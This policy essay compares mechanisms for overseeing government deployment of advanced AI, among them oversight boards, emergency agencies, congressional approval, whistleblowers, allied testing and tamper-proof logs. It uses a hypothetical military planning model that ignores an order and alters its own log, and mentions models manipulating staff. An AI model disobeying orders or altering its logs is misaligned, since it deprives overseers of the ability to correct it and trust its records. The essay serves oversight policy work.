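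Deeks's book also suggests an expert board. Patel (2025) reviews the book in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* and calls this type of oversight critical, but says the privacy board would need a much broader mission and far more resources to do the job itself.

An advisory board could warn Congress about the planning model if the agency told the board about the fault, but it could not stop the launch. The board would also be easy to disable. In January 2025, President Trump removed three members of the privacy board, which left it with one member and no quorum. The nuclear safety board also lacked a quorum.

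### A board that can stop a project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes an oversight board for a hypothetical American government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks. Congress would give the board legal power to approve or forbid important steps. Its members would be civilian experts in AI risk, with as much access to data centres, staff and information as on-site contractors have.

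Junior staff could also halt work. The plan applies this power to training runs, but if the agency used the same procedure for deployments, the week might begin as follows:

1. The engineer asks a designated senior colleague to pause the model. This colleague has no contact with the model while on duty, so the model cannot manipulate them.
2. The pause begins at once. Within about an hour, the engineer sends a written justification to the project's compliance and risk-monitoring teams.
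3. If they find the concern credible, it goes to the board and a senior government official within several more hours.
4. The board decides whether to extend the pause. Before the project can go on, the technical team must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a particular use.

The news would therefore reach people outside the project's own chain of command within a day. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the American system for urgent intelligence warnings as a model for delivering it. In its first year, that system cut the time a critical report took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

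The board's power over a military launch is less certain. Hastings-Woodhouse wants it to judge technical safety and leave strategic decisions to others, but accepts that the two overlap. The Pentagon could argue that using the model in an operation is a strategic decision. The board could reply that the launch needs its approval because it would connect the model to new systems, and the plan requires a board supermajority to approve any major expansion of a model's access.

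If junior staff can halt work on a model, a rival government's spy among them could abuse that right. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore require senior approval for any pause longer than an hour. A more cautious rule would let junior staff only request a pause, but a dangerous model might act while managers considered the request.

A bigger drawback is that the board would often have to refuse. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses will likely be necessary. Officials who fear that China will overtake them will find this hard to accept. In the test case, though, a delay of a few weeks would do little harm to a command that can keep using its existing planning methods, but may do a lot to one already at war.

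Qualified members would also be hard to find. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic AI risk, so a distinguished career in AI would not be enough. The plan suggests recruiting from the government's testing centre and independent groups such as METR, which evaluates frontier models.

### An agency with emergency powers

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a permanent agency with protected funding and fixed terms for its leaders. The agency would normally review a frontier model for 30 days before release. In an emergency, it could issue a temporary order after a 72-hour investigation. The order would lapse unless the agency published a written finding, with independent validation, within 30 days.

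This timetable suits the test case, because a 72-hour review would finish four days before the launch. Rasser responds to the objection that three days is too short by saying that the agency would only be checking a specific claim against results it already had. For a state model, that would work only if the agency had tested the model earlier.

The agency could also restrict the planning model rather than ban it. For example, it might let the command use the model on a separate computer, with extra monitoring and no ability to send orders. The military would then lose less when the agency acts cautiously, and officials would be less reluctant to report a fault.

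Rasser wrote the proposal after the June action against Anthropic and applies it to private developers, so Congress would have to extend it to government ones. Congress would also have to fund it. The Commerce Department's testing centre, which Rasser wants to build on, has about 30 staff. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped version would cost about $84 million a year.

A law that let any board or agency overrule the Pentagon could face a constitutional challenge, since the president commands the armed forces. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) also ask how overseers can stay independent while the Supreme Court is strengthening the president's control of the executive branch. A law could reduce the risk by allowing the president to issue a written override of a delay and requiring prompt notice to Congress.

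### Presidential sign-off

US law already requires the president to personally approve covert actions and tell selected members of Congress about them. Deeks (2023), in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, proposes similar rules for high-risk AI. Before an agency used such a system, the president would have to sign an "AI Determination" stating that the system was necessary for national security, its use would be lawful, and its benefits outweighed its risks.

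The president would have to notify certain congressional committees soon afterwards and keep them informed of significant failures. If requiring the president's signature proved too slow, a cabinet member could sign instead.

A model that ignored an order and altered its log would probably count as a significant failure, so the committees should hear about it. They could not block the launch on their own, but they could question the defence secretary in private or threaten the programme's funding. The president might also choose to wait, having personally signed a statement that the model was worth the risk.

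The rule Deeks proposes would cover systems that could start a conflict, use force by themselves, lead directly to someone's detention or badly damage foreign relations if exposed. It might not cover the planning model, which only drafts plans for human officers, even though the model's mistakes could get people killed.

Patel points out that the covert action law covers separate, identifiable operations, while a military AI system may run all day and contribute to thousands of decisions. Congress would have to decide which of those decisions should be reported. Patel also doubts that legislators and their staff could evaluate the information.

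The government is also short of AI expertise. *Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from Deeks's book, quotes a national commission as saying that many officials its staff interviewed freely admitted they did not understand basic AI concepts.

### Approval by Congress

O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes banning AI from certain sensitive government work unless Congress has passed a law approving the specific system. Candidates for the ban include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the United States. The proposal would still allow testing and narrow AI tools that pose less danger to people's liberty.

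The agency would have to send Congress a technical description, test results, planned safeguards and a list of permitted users. Officials who wilfully used an unapproved system would face civil and criminal penalties, as would companies that wilfully helped them.

A model for overseas operations would probably fall outside O'Keefe's categories. If Congress had included it, the engineer's discovery could stop the launch without another vote. O'Keefe suggests that Congress could make an approval void whenever the agency broke a required safeguard, and a reliable log would be an obvious one to require. Once the approval was void, the agency's lawyers would have to tell the command that using the model was illegal.

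The main objection is that a gridlocked Congress would leave the ban in place, even for a useful and well-tested system. O'Keefe finds this concern reasonable but thinks that automating the government without stronger oversight would be disastrous. He notes that early Congresses decided the exact number of troops and their daily rations.

O'Keefe would also give Congress its own AI research office, whose staff would have security clearances and secure computers. The office would have separate teams for the majority and minority parties, so each side would have experts it trusted. Congress would then not have to rely on the executive branch to interpret the executive branch's own tests.

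### Inspectors general and auditors

Most large federal agencies already have an inspector general, an internal watchdog who can obtain agency records, subpoena outside documents and receive complaints. But the Pentagon's inspector general cannot stop a model's deployment, and the defence secretary can block an investigation on national security grounds. If that happens, the inspector general must tell Congress within 30 days. Presidents can also dismiss inspectors general. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025, including the Pentagon's.

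Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that ordinary inspectors general have enough technical knowledge and suggests a special inspector general for a government AGI project. Congress created similar posts to monitor the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the bank rescues of 2008.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has the advantage of working for Congress, not the president. It can find weaknesses that would make a bad launch more likely, but its audits take too long to catch a fault that appears in the final week before launch. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that GAO found the Pentagon office in charge of responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

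### Courts and whistleblowers

A court could order the Pentagon to wait, but only if someone with a right to sue knew about the model, and hardly anyone would. Judges can work with classified evidence, as they already do on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a secret court that approves some American spying. Patel suggests that Congress could require agencies to give this court information about the AI they use in surveillance, such as its training data and error rates. That would help with a model that chose whom to spy on, but not with one that planned military operations.

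Whistleblowers could bring a problem to Congress, but the usual route is slow. Under a 1998 law, employees of American intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If both used all their time, the committees would hear about the altered log two weeks after the launch.

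*Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, proposes giving national security whistleblowers more freedom to speak to Congress. Direct contact with cleared committee staff could cut the time a complaint takes to reach Congress from three weeks to a day, without making any secrets public.

Legal protection for whistleblowers may be too narrow. Federal law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but an engineer might know only that a model had behaved strangely. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. The plan also includes an internal channel for dissent, in which a representative would raise the engineer's concerns without revealing to managers who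 had complained.

### Testing by an ally

A trusted foreign government could test a state's model without depending on that state's budget or ministers. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests American companies' models. Britain and the United States have shared secrets about nuclear weapons since 1958, so they could in principle share secrets about military AI.

*Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) describes a lecture in which Deeks said that allies can give the United States a reason to respect legal and democratic standards. In the test case, an ally could not forbid the launch, but it could refuse to let the model use its bases, networks or intelligence. It would first need to know about the fault, which the Pentagon would have little reason to disclose. An ally that hoped to receive a copy of the model might also not voice its doubts.

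Rasser says most allies' institutes lack the computing power, access to models and experts with security clearances needed to review frontier systems. He proposes that allies start by agreeing to accept one another's security evaluations.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* describes a more ambitious option: having several democratic countries build advanced AI together. Foreign engineers might then see an altered log themselves, and their governments could delay the model's launch if the founding agreement gave them a vote. Such a project would limit any one country's power over the model, but negotiating it could take years.

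### Limits on whom the model obeys

Human staff are a check on governments because they can refuse an order or tell a journalist about it. In 2024, some South Korean commanders refused orders when their president briefly imposed martial law. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that AI systems built for obedience would neither refuse orders nor report them to journalists. Better alignment would not solve this, since a perfectly obedient model would obey even an official planning a coup.

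Forethought lists several limits that governments could build into their models or the systems around them:

- training a model to obey the law as well as its instructions;
- requiring several people to authorise a dangerous action;
- capping how much autonomous force any one person can command;
- restricting where an autonomous weapon can operate.

The second limit could apply to the launch itself. If the model's final activation required a code from an official outside the command, that official could withhold it until someone explained the altered log.

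Building a model that obeys the law is harder. Developers would have to decide which laws the model should follow and what it should do when lawyers disagree. A model that wrongly refused a lawful order in battle could also lead to deaths. Forethought admits that some rules may slow the adoption of AI and prefers rules that add protection without making military systems much less capable.

Forethought also proposes that agencies log all their use of AI and automatically warn a court or congressional committee when a model behaves suspiciously. The warning could reach Congress within minutes, even if the engineer's managers wanted to hide the problem. Agencies would have to keep the log on a separate system, because the model in the test case can change its own log.

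*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) proposes treating models on classified networks somewhat like employees with security clearances. The government would list disqualifying behaviours, monitor models continuously and withdraw the authority of any model that showed one. If tampering with logs were on the list, a model that did so could not be launched until after a formal review. The review would be independent only if someone outside the agency conducted it.

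### Which designs governments have adopted

Governments already use most of these designs in some form, but usually for dangers other than AI, for civilian AI, or without giving the overseer the power to stop anything.

| Design | Outsiders who could learn within the week | Who could delay the launch? | Closest existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One law for all developers | The regulator | The regulator, unless the president grants an exemption | EU AI Act, for civilian systems |
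| Regulator in another ministry | The regulator, if it has clearances and a right to reports | The regulator | Britain's civilian inspectors at warhead factories |
| Research centres as assessors | The centre, if it is still testing | Only the agencies in charge | FedRAMP, for cloud services |
| Advisory board | The board, if someone tells it | Only the agencies in charge | US privacy and nuclear safety boards |
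| Board with binding powers | The board, within a day | Project staff, then the board | US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for civilian reactors |
| Agency with emergency powers | The agency, if someone reports the fault | The agency, after 72 hours | None found for state models |
| Presidential sign-off | Congressional committees | The president | US covert action law |
| Approval by Congress | Congress, if the approval requires reports | Congress, through conditions set in advance | None found for AI |
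| Inspectors general and auditors | The inspector general, if someone complains | Only the agencies in charge | Already exist in the US |
| Courts | A judge, if someone brings a case | The judge | US surveillance court, for some spying |
| Allied testing | The ally, if it has access | The ally, but only on its own bases and networks | Britain's tests of private American models |
| Automatic warnings | A committee or court | Nobody, unless the warning also suspends the model | None found |

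No government appears to have given an outside civilian body the power to stop the deployment of a classified military model. According to Handrinos, Deeks expects Congress to keep taking small steps unless a major crisis forces a larger change. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) recommends using the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes. The covert action law developed over several years, after investigators exposed abuses by the intelligence agencies in the 1970s and the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran in the 1980s.
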